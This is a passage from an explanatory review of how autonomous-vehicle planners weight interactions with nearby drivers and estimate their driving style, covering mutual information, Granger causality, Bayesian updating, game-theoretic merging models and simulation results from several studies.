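| Distance | 15 m | 8 m |
| Distance factor | e^(−0.75) = 0.47 | e^(−0.4) = 0.67 |
| Difference in acceleration | 0.3 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Similarity factor | e^(−0.3) = 0.74 | e^(−1.6) = 0.20 |
| Weight w | 0.35 | 0.14 |

C ranks first by distance alone, but B ranks first by the product, with about two and a half times the weight of C. A driver would probably also say that the ego vehicle is braking because B is braking, and that C is simply passing.

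The ranking depends on the scales. If the scale for acceleration were 4 m/s² instead of 1, a mismatch in acceleration would matter less and C would rank slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.44. The ranking reverses at about 3.7 m/s². Anyone who uses such a formula therefore has to justify the scales with data.

### Where the signals go wrong

Two cars can brake alike without either affecting the other. For example, the ego vehicle might be slowing for a red light at 1.2 m/s² while a car 8 metres away in the next lane slows for the same light at 1.1 m/s². The other car's weight is 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.61, well above the 0.35 for car B, although the ego driver would have braked the same way if the other car had not been there. The light is what statisticians call a common cause, and speed limits, bends and hills can have the same effect.

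The formula fails more dangerously when a car cuts in. Suppose a car enters the ego vehicle's lane 8 metres ahead while accelerating at 1 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s². Their accelerations differ by 4 m/s², so the new car's weight is 0.67 × 0.018 = 0.01. A car 50 metres ahead that happens to be braking at 3 m/s² gets 0.08. The car that caused the emergency therefore gets about one-seventh of the weight of one that hardly matters. Multiplying the two factors makes this worse, because if one is near zero, the weight is small however large the other is.

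The same thing happens in ordinary merging, where an AV most needs to understand nearby drivers. If an AV on a slip road accelerates at 1 m/s² and a conservative driver on the motorway slows at 0.5 m/s² to let it in, their similarity is 0.22. If an aggressive driver instead accelerates at 1 m/s² to close the gap, the similarity is 1. Both drivers are responding to the AV, but the one who yields appears almost unconnected to it. This is because acceleration similarity is a sign of following, and when drivers negotiate over a gap, one often speeds up while the other slows down.

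Acceleration similarity adds no information in steady traffic. When everyone is driving at a constant speed, all the accelerations are close to zero, so every pair of cars has a similarity near 1, and the product of similarity and distance is no different from distance alone. A driver who tailgates the AV at a constant speed would stand out only by being close. Correlation is undefined in this case because the accelerations don't vary.

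Driving style also affects acceleration similarity. Itkonen and colleagues found that drivers who keep a long gap smooth out the leader's speed changes. A conservative driver may therefore watch the car ahead as carefully as an aggressive one but match its acceleration less closely. If an AV's software treats this lower similarity as weak interaction, it may underestimate how much a conservative driver will react when the car ahead brakes hard.

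Some researchers use differences in motion as a sign of interaction instead of similarities. For vehicles in the same lane, Gao and colleagues use

w = e^(−d/λ₁ − λ₂/Δv)

where Δv is the difference in speed and λ₁ and λ₂ set the scales. Here a larger difference raises the weight, which makes sense because two cars at different speeds may soon be in conflict. This handles a slow car that cuts in much better than the product of distance and acceleration similarity does. But as Δv approaches zero, so does the weight, even for a car 5 metres behind. TTC has the same blind spot for steady tailgating.

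Acceleration similarity suits cars that are already moving together, but a difference in acceleration is the better signal when their paths are about to conflict, so neither is a general measure of interaction. An AV that used acceleration similarity would need a separate check for danger that low similarity could not override. For example, it could use either the product of the similarity and distance terms or a weight based on time to collision (TTC), whichever is larger.

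### Measuring dependence instead

Mutual information is a more general way to ask whether two vehicles' movements are related. It measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

I = sum over all x and y of p(x, y) × log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of the values x and y occurring together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If the two quantities are independent, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so I is also 0. Unlike correlation, mutual information also detects relationships that do not follow a straight line.

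In the lane-change warning study, Zhang and colleagues used mutual information to set the weights between vehicles. For each pair, they compared the cars' recent positions along and across the road, which gives four combinations, and kept the largest value. They then trained the same prediction network separately with weights based on mutual information, inverse distance, and inverse distance along the road only. They used data from 173 lane changes and kept a fifth of these for testing.

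| Time ahead | Mutual information | Inverse distance | Inverse distance along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.94 m | 1.45 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 s | 1.26 m | 1.99 m | 1.87 m |
| 3 s | 1.45 m | 1.74 m | 1.73 m |
| 4 s | 1.84 m | 2.49 m | 2.26 m |

Mutual information had the lowest average error in predicted position at every horizon, between 17% and 37% below ordinary inverse distance. For sideways position alone, however, inverse distance was more accurate at 1.5 seconds and slightly more accurate at 2 seconds.

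In one scene the researchers examined, distance produced strong links between cars that were driving side by side and posed little risk to each other. In another, the distance-based link between a lane-changing car and a car in a different lane kept growing and peaked when both were travelling steadily in their own lanes. Mutual information linked the lane-changing car most strongly to the cars around the gap it was entering, then to its new leader after the lane change.

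This is the most direct evidence that relying on distance can misidentify which drivers are interacting, but it is limited. The test set contained only about 35 lane changes from one site. With distance along the road, the average error was larger at 1.5 seconds than at 3, which suggests that chance played a part, since predicting further ahead should be harder. There is no independent record of which drivers were influencing each other, so the interpretation of individual scenes rests on the researchers' judgement. Zhang and colleagues also tested their warning system in simulation, but they compared it with no warning and a TTC-based warning, which does not isolate the effect of the weights.

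Mutual information also has weaknesses. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which driver is leading. It does not rule out common causes, so two cars slowing for the same red light will have related movements. When researchers calculate it from positions, two cars cruising at constant speeds can score highly without interacting, because one car's position is enough to work out the other's.

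Granger causality also accounts for direction and delay. One vehicle "Granger-causes" a second if the first vehicle's past movements improve a prediction of the second's next movement that already uses the second's own past. This is similar to lagged correlation, but it first accounts for what each driver was already doing.

In *Exploring Vehicular Interaction from Trajectories Based on Granger Causality*, Liao, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to four vehicles merging from a ramp. A standard version of the method found false links, such as cars far behind affecting the one in front, or a driver being increasingly influenced by a car with two others in between. The researchers corrected this by estimating a region of possible conflict around each car, based on its speed and the shape of the road, and reducing the influence of vehicles that posed little conflict. The statistical method therefore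 needed a measure based partly on distance to give sensible results.

To check the corrected version, they scrambled one car's movements at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. It rose most for the cars with the strongest estimated influence. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both results come from the same network. For two of the four cars, scrambling lowered the error, which is hard to explain if their movements carried useful information.

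Their method also gave different results for two drivers with different styles, each recorded on 20 merges. The conservative driver usually merged behind the car on the main road, and the average interaction strength peaked at 0.41. The aggressive driver accelerated to merge in front, and the peak was 0.92. The sign of the interaction was positive for the conservative driver, which indicates following, and mostly negative for the aggressive one, which indicates taking the lead. A method that allows negative links can therefore represent the kind of merging that acceleration similarity misses, though two drivers are too few to show that the pattern is general.

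Liao and colleagues warn that Granger causality "is not the real cause". For example, if one driver always reacts to a traffic light slightly before another, the first driver's braking will help predict the second's, and the method will detect an influence that does not exist. Liao and colleagues leave traffic lights and signs to future work. An AV that can see the light has an advantage because its software can include the light in the prediction and then measure how much the other car's motion improves it.

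A neural network can also learn the weights. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) uses learned importance coefficients alongside distance thresholds and TTC. However, in tests by Su and colleagues, networks with learned weights did worst, with position errors of more than 4 metres. In one case they examined, the network had given every car the same weight, a third each when there were three cars and a quarter each when a fourth arrived.

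### Combining acceleration and distance

The closest published methods combine acceleration with distance, but they treat acceleration as a sign that a driver is responding to something. They do not measure how similar two cars' accelerations are.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) scored each scene in a set of Waymo recordings for interactivity to find difficult scenes for testing AV planners. They call the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes Interactive1k. One part of the score adds up the ego vehicle's changes in acceleration, each divided by the distance to the nearest road user. A change of 2 m/s² counts as 0.4 if the nearest road user is 5 metres away, and as 0.05 at 40 metres.

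This part makes up 0.15 of the total. Changes in steering are treated the same way and have the same weight. The rest comes from the number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's (0.30), the time spent with a TTC below 3 seconds (0.20), the number of road users within 40 metres at the start (0.10) and the distance to the goal (0.10). The researchers cap each part so that one extreme value cannot dominate, and they halve the total if the route involves no turn or lane change.

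In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle brakes hard with another car 8 metres away, so this score rises where acceleration similarity drops sharply. But it describes a whole scene and does not identify which vehicle caused the reaction. It would also rise if the ego vehicle braked for a red light with another car close by. A simple IDM-based planner scored 15 out of 100 on the selected scenes and 55 on randomly chosen ones, with IDM traffic in both. The selected scenes are harder, but not necessarily because of interaction, since the score also favours longer routes and routes with turns or lane changes.

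*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two kinds of information, to label 7.31 million recorded interactions by intensity. Its measure adds three parts: how much the vehicle changes its speed and accelerates or brakes, how quickly the collision risk is rising, and how close other road users are, with more weight for those ahead and those approaching fast. For merging, the parts are weighted 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, respectively. Adding the parts avoids the main fault of multiplying them, which is that a low value in one can cancel a high value in another. The researchers note that closeness is still not enough in a forced merge, where the risk also depends on how each driver expects the other to respond.

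None of these methods multiplies distance by acceleration similarity, and none of the comparisons described here shows what acceleration similarity adds to distance. Su and colleagues compared two kinds of distance link, and Zhang and colleagues compared distance with mutual information. The case for multiplying the two signals therefore rests on reasoning about how drivers follow each other, not on measured gains in prediction.

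Researchers could test the combination fairly easily by training the same prediction network with distance alone, with acceleration similarity alone and with both, then comparing the errors on the same recordings. They would need to report results for following, merging and cut-ins separately, because most motorway driving is following, where the product of the two signals should do well. A good average could therefore hide the cases in which the product gives the most dangerous car almost no weight.

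## How does an autonomous vehicle use a neighbour's style when it decides what to do?

An AV can use a neighbour's style to predict how that driver would react to each move it could make, and then choose the move with the best expected result. In the slip-road example, the AV is level with a gap between a lorry and the car behind it. Its software measures how that car is moving, estimates the driver's style, and predicts whether the driver would slow down if the AV merged. The AV then signals, merges or waits. The software uses the driver's reaction to update its estimate, and may change its plan.

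### Estimating style while driving

Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat the AV's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a series of decisions made while part of the situation is hidden. The AV observes every car's position and speed, but not each driver's IDM and MOBIL settings. The planner bases its decisions on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of these hidden settings.

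Fixed rules are a simpler way to estimate style. Hang, Zhang and Lv (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, score aggressiveness from 0 to 1 using a car's speed and its yaw rate, which is how quickly it is turning. A fast car that turns sharply scores high. The score needs no history, but it works poorly on the slip road. A driver who speeds up to close a gap barely turns, so the rules rate the car no higher than normal unless its speed exceeds the top of the scale. The score also ignores what the AV is doing, so it cannot distinguish a driver who is blocking the AV from one who has a clear road ahead.

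### How one reaction shifts the estimate

Bayes' rule lets the AV learn from the driver's reaction:

P(style given reaction) = P(reaction given style) × P(style) ÷ the sum of the same product over all styles

Suppose the AV signals to move into a gap in traffic. The driver behind the gap can speed up to close it, hold a steady speed or slow down. The table gives invented probabilities for each reaction.

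| Reaction to the signal | Aggressive | Normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the gap | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Holds speed | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Eases off | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Before the signal, the AV's software assumes that 20% of drivers are aggressive, 50% normal and 30% conservative. The driver then closes the gap. The software multiplies each style's share by the probability that a driver of that style would close the gap, which gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for aggressive, 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for normal and 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for conservative. These products add up to 0.235, so the probability that the driver is aggressive is now 0.12 ÷ 0.235 = 51%.

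| | Aggressive | Normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After the driver closes the gap | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| If the driver then eases off | 19% | 64% | 17% |
| If the driver closes the gap further instead | 78% | 22% | under 1% |

The last row is correct only if the second reaction is separate evidence. An AV's sensors may record a neighbour ten times a second, so one press of the accelerator spans many readings. Software that counted each reading as a new reaction would raise the probability that the driver is aggressive to nearly 1 within a second.

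The probabilities also have to depend on the situation. If the lorry ahead speeds up, drivers of all three styles will tend to speed up too. The three probabilities of accelerating are then nearly equal, so seeing the neighbour accelerate should hardly change the autonomous vehicle's belief about the neighbour's style.

A planner that relies on these percentages needs them to be calibrated, so that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is a main aim of *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026). Its method applies Bayes' rule repeatedly to highD recordings and can handle missing observations. It estimates a driver's intention to change lanes rather than their style, but the updating works in the same way.

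For some decisions, an estimate of the neighbour's intention may be enough. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, predict a neighbour's lane change about three to four seconds before it happens. The AV then brakes early to open a gap, or moves to another lane if there is room. Both responses avoided a collision in the recorded cases the study evaluated. Style matters more on the slip road, because the driver's next move depends on what the AV does.

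In 2017 simulations by Sunberg and colleagues, planners that estimated each driver's hidden settings performed nearly as well as one that knew them. The gap was smallest when the hidden settings were correlated with ones the AV could measure. For example, if fast drivers are also reluctant to yield, the AV can infer a lot from speed alone. The three drivers whom Kesting and Treiber recorded in Stuttgart did not show such a clear pattern, so an AV on a real road may have to rely more on how drivers react.

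### A merging game

The best move for the AV depends on what the driver behind the gap does, and vice versa. Game theory models this by giving each side a payoff for every combination of moves. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes payoffs that typically combine safety, comfort and efficiency. A driver's style can then be represented by the weight given to each.

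Suppose the AV can merge now or wait, and the driver can slow down or keep going. In the table below, the driver's scores out of 10 and the AV's payoffs are invented. The weights come from the 2020 planner by Hang and colleagues, which weights safety, comfort and efficiency at 10%, 10% and 80% for an aggressive style, 50%, 30% and 20% for a normal one, and 70%, 20% and 10% for a conservative one.

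| Outcome | Safety | Comfort | Efficiency | Aggressive driver's payoff | Normal driver's payoff | Conservative driver's payoff | AV's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV merges, driver eases off | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8 |
| AV merges, driver presses on | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −10 |
| AV waits, driver eases off | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 3 |
| AV waits, driver presses on | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 4 |

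For example, a conservative driver who eases off for the merging AV gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.2.

An aggressive driver does better by pressing on whatever the AV does, so the AV should wait, for a payoff of 4 instead of −10. A conservative driver does better by easing off if the AV merges, so the AV should merge, for a payoff of 8. A normal driver responds the same way as a conservative one. The AV's best move therefore depends on the driver's style, even though the gap and the speeds are the same.

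A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither side would gain by changing only its own move. With an aggressive driver, the only equilibrium is for the AV to wait while the driver keeps going. With a conservative driver, there are two. Either the AV merges and the driver slows down, or the AV waits and the driver keeps going, since a driver with nobody merging in front has no reason to slow down. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two will happen.

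A Stackelberg solution makes one side the leader. If the AV leads, its software works out the driver's best reply to each move. The conservative driver eases off if the AV merges, which gives the AV a payoff of 8, and presses on if the AV waits, which gives it 4. The AV therefore merges. This assumes that the driver sees the AV's move in time to respond and treats it as final.

In practice, the driver's style is rarely certain. Lin and Tian note that researchers often model on-ramp merging as a Bayesian game, in which a player has only probabilities for the other player's type. If p is the probability that the driver is aggressive, merging is worth 8 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 8 − 18p to the AV. Waiting is worth 4, because drivers of every style keep going when the AV waits. Merging is therefore better only if p is below about 22%.

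With the beliefs from the earlier example, the AV would narrowly choose to merge at first, since p is 20% and merging is worth 4.4. After the driver closes the gap, p rises to 51% and merging is worth −1.2, so the AV should wait. If the driver then eases off, p falls to 19% and merging is the better move again.

### Nash and Stackelberg in the 2020 planner

Hang and colleagues applied both solutions to an AV whose own style could be aggressive, normal or conservative. In the 2020 planner, the style weights describe the AV, so that passengers can choose how it drives. The planner does not estimate the neighbouring driver's style.

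The autonomous vehicle (AV) tries to minimise its costs. The safety cost rises as the gap shrinks and as the closing speed grows, the comfort cost rises with the square of acceleration, and the efficiency cost rises as the AV's speed moves further from the speed limit or the speed of the car ahead, whichever is lower. In the Nash version of the game, the AV and the neighbouring car each minimise their own cost, treating the other's move as fixed. In the Stackelberg version, the AV leads and takes the neighbour's best reply into account.

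The researchers tested the planner in simulation. In one scenario, the AV's lane was ending. The AV was travelling at 20 m/s, 2 metres ahead of a car moving at 15 m/s in the next lane. A negative gap means that the AV merged behind that car.

| AV's style | Solution | Time until it decided to change lane | Gap | AV's speed | Other car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Nash | 2.2 s | 13.8 m | 24.2 m/s | 18.7 m/s |
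| Aggressive | Stackelberg | 2.7 s | 16.5 m | 24.8 m/s | 19.2 m/s |
| Normal | Nash | 5.0 s | 18.1 m | 23.3 m/s | 20.8 m/s |
| Normal | Stackelberg | 5.4 s | 18.9 m | 23.4 m/s | 20.9 m/s |
| Conservative | Nash | 7.0 s | −1.4 m | 17.0 m/s | 21.5 m/s |
| Conservative | Stackelberg | 7.2 s | −2.0 m | 11.1 m/s | 21.5 m/s |

For the normal style, the Stackelberg version had 20–22% lower costs than the Nash version in this scenario. In a second scenario, overtaking on a curved road, its costs were 26–31% lower. There the aggressive and normal AVs moved left to overtake, while the conservative one stayed behind the slower car.

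In these comparisons, leading helped the AV when the other car responded as the model predicted. The only baseline was the other version of the same planner, so the results do not show that the planner is better than one without styles. The costs are also a weak measure of safety, because the planner was built to minimise them.

In the last row of the table, the AV entered the new lane at 11 m/s, just behind a car doing 21.5 m/s. This run had the lowest safety cost of the six, but the cost covers only the car ahead and the one alongside. It leaves out the next driver behind in that lane, who on a busy motorway would have had to brake hard for an AV moving at about half the speed of the traffic.

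The 2022 planner by Hang and colleagues added the missing estimate of the neighbour's aggressiveness and uses this score to enlarge a risk zone around the neighbour's car. The zone's length is proportional to e^κ, where κ is the score, so the zone around a driver with a score of 0.7 is about 50% longer than around one with 0.3. If the risk at the AV's position exceeds a limit, the AV must stay in its lane, or return to it if the lane change has already begun.

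The researchers tuned two versions of this planner to imitate two people, one of whom changed lanes faster than the other. Three other people then drove the neighbouring car in a simulator. In the tightest of three set-ups, the version based on the slower person gave way to two of the three drivers, as that person had done, while the version based on the faster person merged in front of all three. Whether the AV gave way therefore depended on its own style as well as its neighbour's.

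### TGLD and the treatment of trust

*TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for "trust-aware game-theoretic lane-changing decision", uses style to predict what the human driver will do and adds an estimate of how far that driver trusts the AV. In its on-ramp scenario, AVs exchange information and cooperate with each other, while an AV and a human driver play a non-cooperative game like the one above.

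The human driver's payoff is

U = (1 − γ) × safety + γ × efficiency + (1 − |1 − 2γ|) × comfort

Each term also has a fixed weight, left out here. The style factor γ is 0.7 for aggressive drivers, 0.5 for normal drivers and 0.3 for defensive drivers (the paper's term for conservative). The formula therefore weights safety at 0.3 and efficiency at 0.7 for an aggressive driver, and the reverse for a defensive driver. Comfort has a weight of 0.6 for both and 1.0 for a normal driver. Normal drivers therefore care most about comfort in this model, a side effect of using one number to set three weights. In the 2020 planner, by contrast, comfort matters least to aggressive drivers.

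TGLD does not assume that drivers always pick the move with the highest payoff. It turns payoffs into probabilities:

P(ease off) = e^U(ease off) ÷ (e^U(ease off) + e^U(press on))

Under the payoffs in the invented merging game, an aggressive driver would ease off for a merging AV 20% of the time and a conservative driver 99% of the time. The AV earns a reward for moves likely to get a favourable response from the driver behind.

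The AV also earns a reward for being predictable, measured as the difference between the probabilities of its best and second-best moves. The difference is 0.8 if the AV would merge with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. This reward discourages wavering, but it measures how decisive the planner is, and a decisive AV can still surprise the driver beside it.

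To estimate trust, the software predicts many possible futures for the human-driven car and labels each one "forward" (the driver pulls ahead), "backward" (the driver drops back) or "uncertain". Trust is the share of futures labelled forward or backward. If 70 of 100 futures are forward, 10 backward and 20 uncertain, trust is 0.8. The estimate starts at 0.5 and changes as the driver reacts.

This score measures how clear the driver's plans are more than it measures trust in the ordinary sense. A driver who accelerates hard to block the AV would score high because the prediction is clear, while one who trusts the AV completely but keeps a steady speed might score low.

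Pan and colleagues tested TGLD in a driving simulator with 36 people, 18 aggressive and 18 defensive according to a questionnaire, and no normal group. When the AV signalled to merge, the participants chose whether to yield. They then answered a second questionnaire and were grouped by their answers, 21 as high-trust and 15 as low-trust.

Defensive drivers with high trust in the AV kept the widest margins, with a median minimum headway of 2.44 seconds. For defensive drivers with low trust, the minimum headway fell as low as 0.84 seconds. Merging near aggressive drivers with low trust was somewhat safer, because the AV tended to slow down first. A conservative driver who is unsure about the AV may therefore be harder to merge with than expected.

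The researchers compared the planner with and without the trust estimate in identical simulated merges. With the estimate, average speeds were 13–15 m/s, compared with 11–13 m/s without it, and maximum jerk was significantly lower. Minimum headway did not differ significantly, and there were no collisions. These results support adding the trust estimate, even if it measures something other than trust. They do not show whether the style factor helps, because the researchers did not test the planner without it.

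### Learning the decision from recordings

Researchers can train a network on what human drivers did instead of writing payoffs by hand. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a lane change into three periods. The AV first observes the driver behind the gap and infers their style, then decides whether to change lane, and then carries out the manoeuvre.

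They estimated style from the average, maximum and variability of speed and acceleration. K-means sorted the recorded drivers into three groups, and a network learned to assign new drivers to those groups. Two further networks then estimate how cooperative the driver is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first uses motion and the style label, and the second uses distances and relative speeds. A weight that changes with the situation combines them:

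cooperation = α × style-based score + (1 − α) × situation-based score

If the style-based score is 0.3, the situation-based score is 0.8 and α is 0.6, the combined score is 0.50. So an aggressive driver can get a moderate score when the situation favours yielding. In the trained system, cooperation scores rose from aggressive to conservative drivers, as the researchers intended. This does not confirm that the scores are right, because the researchers had no independent record of how willing each driver was to cooperate.

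The decision network combines the cooperation score with speeds and distances to choose between changing lanes and staying. The researchers trained it to copy recorded choices and, through inverse reinforcement learning, to infer the rewards behind them. They split 307 lane changes from the NGSIM I-80 dataset into 5,295 two-second samples and held back a fifth for testing.

| Method | Accuracy on NGSIM | Accuracy on highD |
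|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL | 61.85% | not reported |
| Behaviour cloning (copying recorded choices) | 84.61% | 78.20% |
| Hierarchical LSTM (a network with memory) | 91.12% | 80.44% |
| Variable-weight model | 92.07% | 82.90% |
| Recurrent network | 95.47% | 80.60% |
| Graph network | 95.94% | 82.17% |
| Transformer | 96.51% | 78.26% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 96.98% | 82.28% |

The system correctly classified the recorded driver as changing lanes or staying in lane in 96.98% of samples. The paper does not report the accuracy of recognising aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, and the 96.98% does not measure how often an AV would change lanes safely.

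About 69% of the samples were of drivers staying in lane, so a program that always predicted "stay" would be 69% accurate, better than IDM and MOBIL. The researchers' system beat the Transformer by about five of the roughly 1,059 test samples. When they applied the trained systems to highD without retraining, their own system had the best F1 score, but its accuracy fell to 82.28%, slightly below the variable-weight model's, because part of what it had learned was specific to one stretch of Californian motorway.

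Qiu and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Using both cooperation scores without style gave 95.09%. Adding style lowered this to 94.71%, a difference of about four samples, so style did not measurably improve the decision. The complete system's 94.71% is also more than two points below the 96.98% in the main comparison, which suggests that small leads in the table depend on details of training.

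Knowing a neighbour's driving style did appear to help the AV carry out the lane change, which requires predicting the path of the car behind the gap.

| Planner | Successful lane changes | Average duration | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 78.12% | 7.01 s | 2.59 m/s³ |
| Qiu and colleagues, without style | 83.75% | 6.67 s | 2.41 m/s³ |
| Qiu and colleagues, with style | 86.83% | 6.55 s | 2.46 m/s³ |

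Adding style raised the success rate by about three percentage points and slightly increased jerk. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the AV, so the test shows only that style helps to predict what a driver was going to do anyway. It did not measure whether style helps to predict who will yield to an AV, which is the harder problem on the slip road.

### Many neighbours at once

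A game between the AV and one driver is easy to solve, but an AV in dense traffic may have 17 cars around it. If each driver can speed up, slow down or hold steady, there are 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) possible combinations of replies to each move the AV makes.

A mean-field game avoids most of this work by replacing the individual drivers with a density, which describes how much traffic of each style is at each point on the road and how it is moving. In *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles*, Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2025) compute it in a loop:

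1. Start with an estimate of the density over the next few seconds.
2. Find the best plan for each style, given that density.
3. Calculate how the density would change if everyone followed those plans.
4. Blend the result with the previous estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

At the end, the plans and the density are consistent with each other, so the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The AV then compares possible paths and prefers those through areas of low density and low risk. The method still checks each path for collisions with individual cars, so some pairwise calculations remain.

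Each style has its own settings. Aggressive drivers want to travel at 32 m/s and react in 0.5 seconds, normal drivers at 24 m/s and 1.0 second, and conservative drivers at 16 m/s and 1.5 seconds. There are also "competitive" and "super-aggressive" drivers. The settings determine how far a car's influence reaches, too. In the formula for influence along the road, a conservative neighbour affects the AV over a distance 2.5 times as long as an aggressive one does. The 2022 planner does the opposite and lengthens the risk zone around aggressive drivers. Neither paper tests which neighbours need attention from farther away.

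Zheng and colleagues simulated lane changes with six pairings of styles for the cars ahead and behind in the target lane, and none ended in a collision. Distances were mostly 15–40 metres with conservative drivers and often 5–15 metres in the aggressive pairings. Two scenarios with 17 neighbours also had no collisions. In the second, however, the cars started closer together, and the AV spent many time steps in what the researchers define as danger, with the nearest car about 8 metres away.

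A further test used recordings of two NGSIM cars. These cars travelled at 2–10 m/s and could not react to the AV, which drove at 20–23 m/s, so the test shows little about how the method would handle real drivers. According to the abstract, the method outperformed conventional game-theoretic planners, but the results include no figures for those planners. The method was also given every simulated driver's style in advance.

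The main doubt about the approach is that an average may not describe a merge well. Averages work well when many drivers each have a small influence, but on the slip road one driver decides whether the gap stays open, and that driver's style matters more than those of the other 16 combined. A mean-field model may therefore be most useful for representing the rest of the traffic, with a separate two-player game for the driver behind the gap.

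### Revising the plan, and acting to learn

A planner can also account for information it will soon gain. The planner that Sunberg and Kochenderfer favour builds a tree of possible futures. It samples possible settings for each neighbour from its belief, simulates their responses to a move with IDM and MOBIL, then updates its belief and continues from there. A move that keeps options open while the AV learns about a driver can therefore score better than one that commits it immediately.

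This planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the two planners described earlier, which learned nothing about individual drivers. It matched or outperformed a simpler method called QMDP, which uses the belief about each driver but acts as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next move. Where the two methods performed equally, most of the benefit came from having that belief, and planning to learn more added little.

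*Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards the lane-changing vehicle for finding out what its neighbour prefers. For instance, drifting slightly towards the lane line may prompt the driver behind to reveal whether they will give way. That driver also learns from the movement how badly the lane changer wants to move over. When fitted to NGSIM, the model predicted mandatory lane changes with up to 20% less error than a version without communication. The desire to learn about the other driver contributed more than the desire to signal, and it varied more between drivers. These results describe how people change lanes, but they do not yet show that an AV should probe its neighbours in the same way.

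Revising a plan also makes the AV harder to predict. In the merging example, its best move went from merging to waiting and back to merging after only two reactions. One remedy is to require stronger evidence for changing a plan than for making it. For example, the AV might start to merge when the probability that the driver is aggressive is below 22%, but give up only if that probability rises above 35%. The right margin depends on how much of the lane change is left, because an AV that is halfway across the line may be safer if it continues.

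### When the estimate is wrong

Mistaking an aggressive driver for a conservative one is usually worse than the reverse. In the merging game, an AV that makes this mistake merges and gets −10 instead of the 4 it would have got by waiting, a loss of 14. An AV that makes the opposite mistake waits and gets 4 instead of the 8 it would have got by merging, a loss of 4. The 22% threshold follows from these losses, since 4 ÷ (4 + 14) ≈ 22%.

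The numbers are invented, but the difference has a physical cause. Suppose the AV merges 15 metres in front of another car while both are travelling at 25 m/s, and holds its speed for the three seconds the merge takes. If the driver behind slows at 0.5 m/s², the gap grows to about 17 metres and is still widening. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks to 10.5 metres, and the car behind is then travelling 3 m/s faster than the AV, with a headway of less than 0.4 seconds. If the AV instead waits when it could have merged safely, it loses a few seconds.

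Waiting by mistake is also easier to correct than merging by mistake. If the AV waits because it took a conservative driver for an aggressive one, that driver may slow down anyway, which shows that the estimate was wrong while the AV can still merge. An AV that has already merged in front of an aggressive driver has fewer options when it detects its mistake.

An AV that treats every driver as aggressive may be too cautious. If merging in front of an aggressive driver scored −100 instead of −10, the AV would merge only when the probability that the driver was aggressive was below 4%. With 20% of drivers aggressive, it would never merge in front of a driver it knew nothing about. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that driving too cautiously can be unsafe because it is unlike how humans drive. Li and colleagues add that people may take advantage of an overly cautious AV.

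Waiting also becomes a worse option as the slip road runs out. If waiting meant stopping at the end of the lane, it might be worth −4 instead of 4, and the threshold would rise from 4% to 11%. The AV should accept more risk of misjudging a driver near the end of the slip road than it would for an optional lane change, where it can stay behind a slow lorry.

Planners can reduce the harm from misjudging a driver's style by using the probabilities of all the styles instead of only the most likely style, as in the example of Ben. The uncertainty-aware planner of Cheng and colleagues also allows for errors in its predictions. But using probabilities helps only if they are realistic. Pan, Qiu, Zheng and their colleagues report no test in which they deliberately gave their planners the wrong style. The closest evidence of the effect of such an error is the poor safety record of the planner that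 assumed every driver was normal.

For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor way to compare style estimators. Suppose two estimators each classify 100 drivers. The first misclassifies 10 aggressive drivers as conservative, and the second misclassifies 10 conservative drivers as aggressive. Both are 90% accurate, but with the losses from the merging game, the first estimator's mistakes add up to a loss of 140 and the second's to a loss of 40.

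## Do style models make automated driving smoother and safer in simulation?

Planners that model human drivers usually outperform simpler ones in simulation, most clearly on smoothness. It is much less clear whether the gain comes from knowing each driver's style, because a new planner tends to differ in several ways from the planners it is compared with. Only an ablation, which removes one part of a system and keeps the rest, can show which difference mattered.

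An AV might drive better if it trains among varied drivers, if it knows the style of each driver around it, or if it allows for errors in its predictions. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. Simulations give some direct support for varied training and for allowing for prediction errors, but much less for knowing individual styles.

### How UAMP allows for uncertainty

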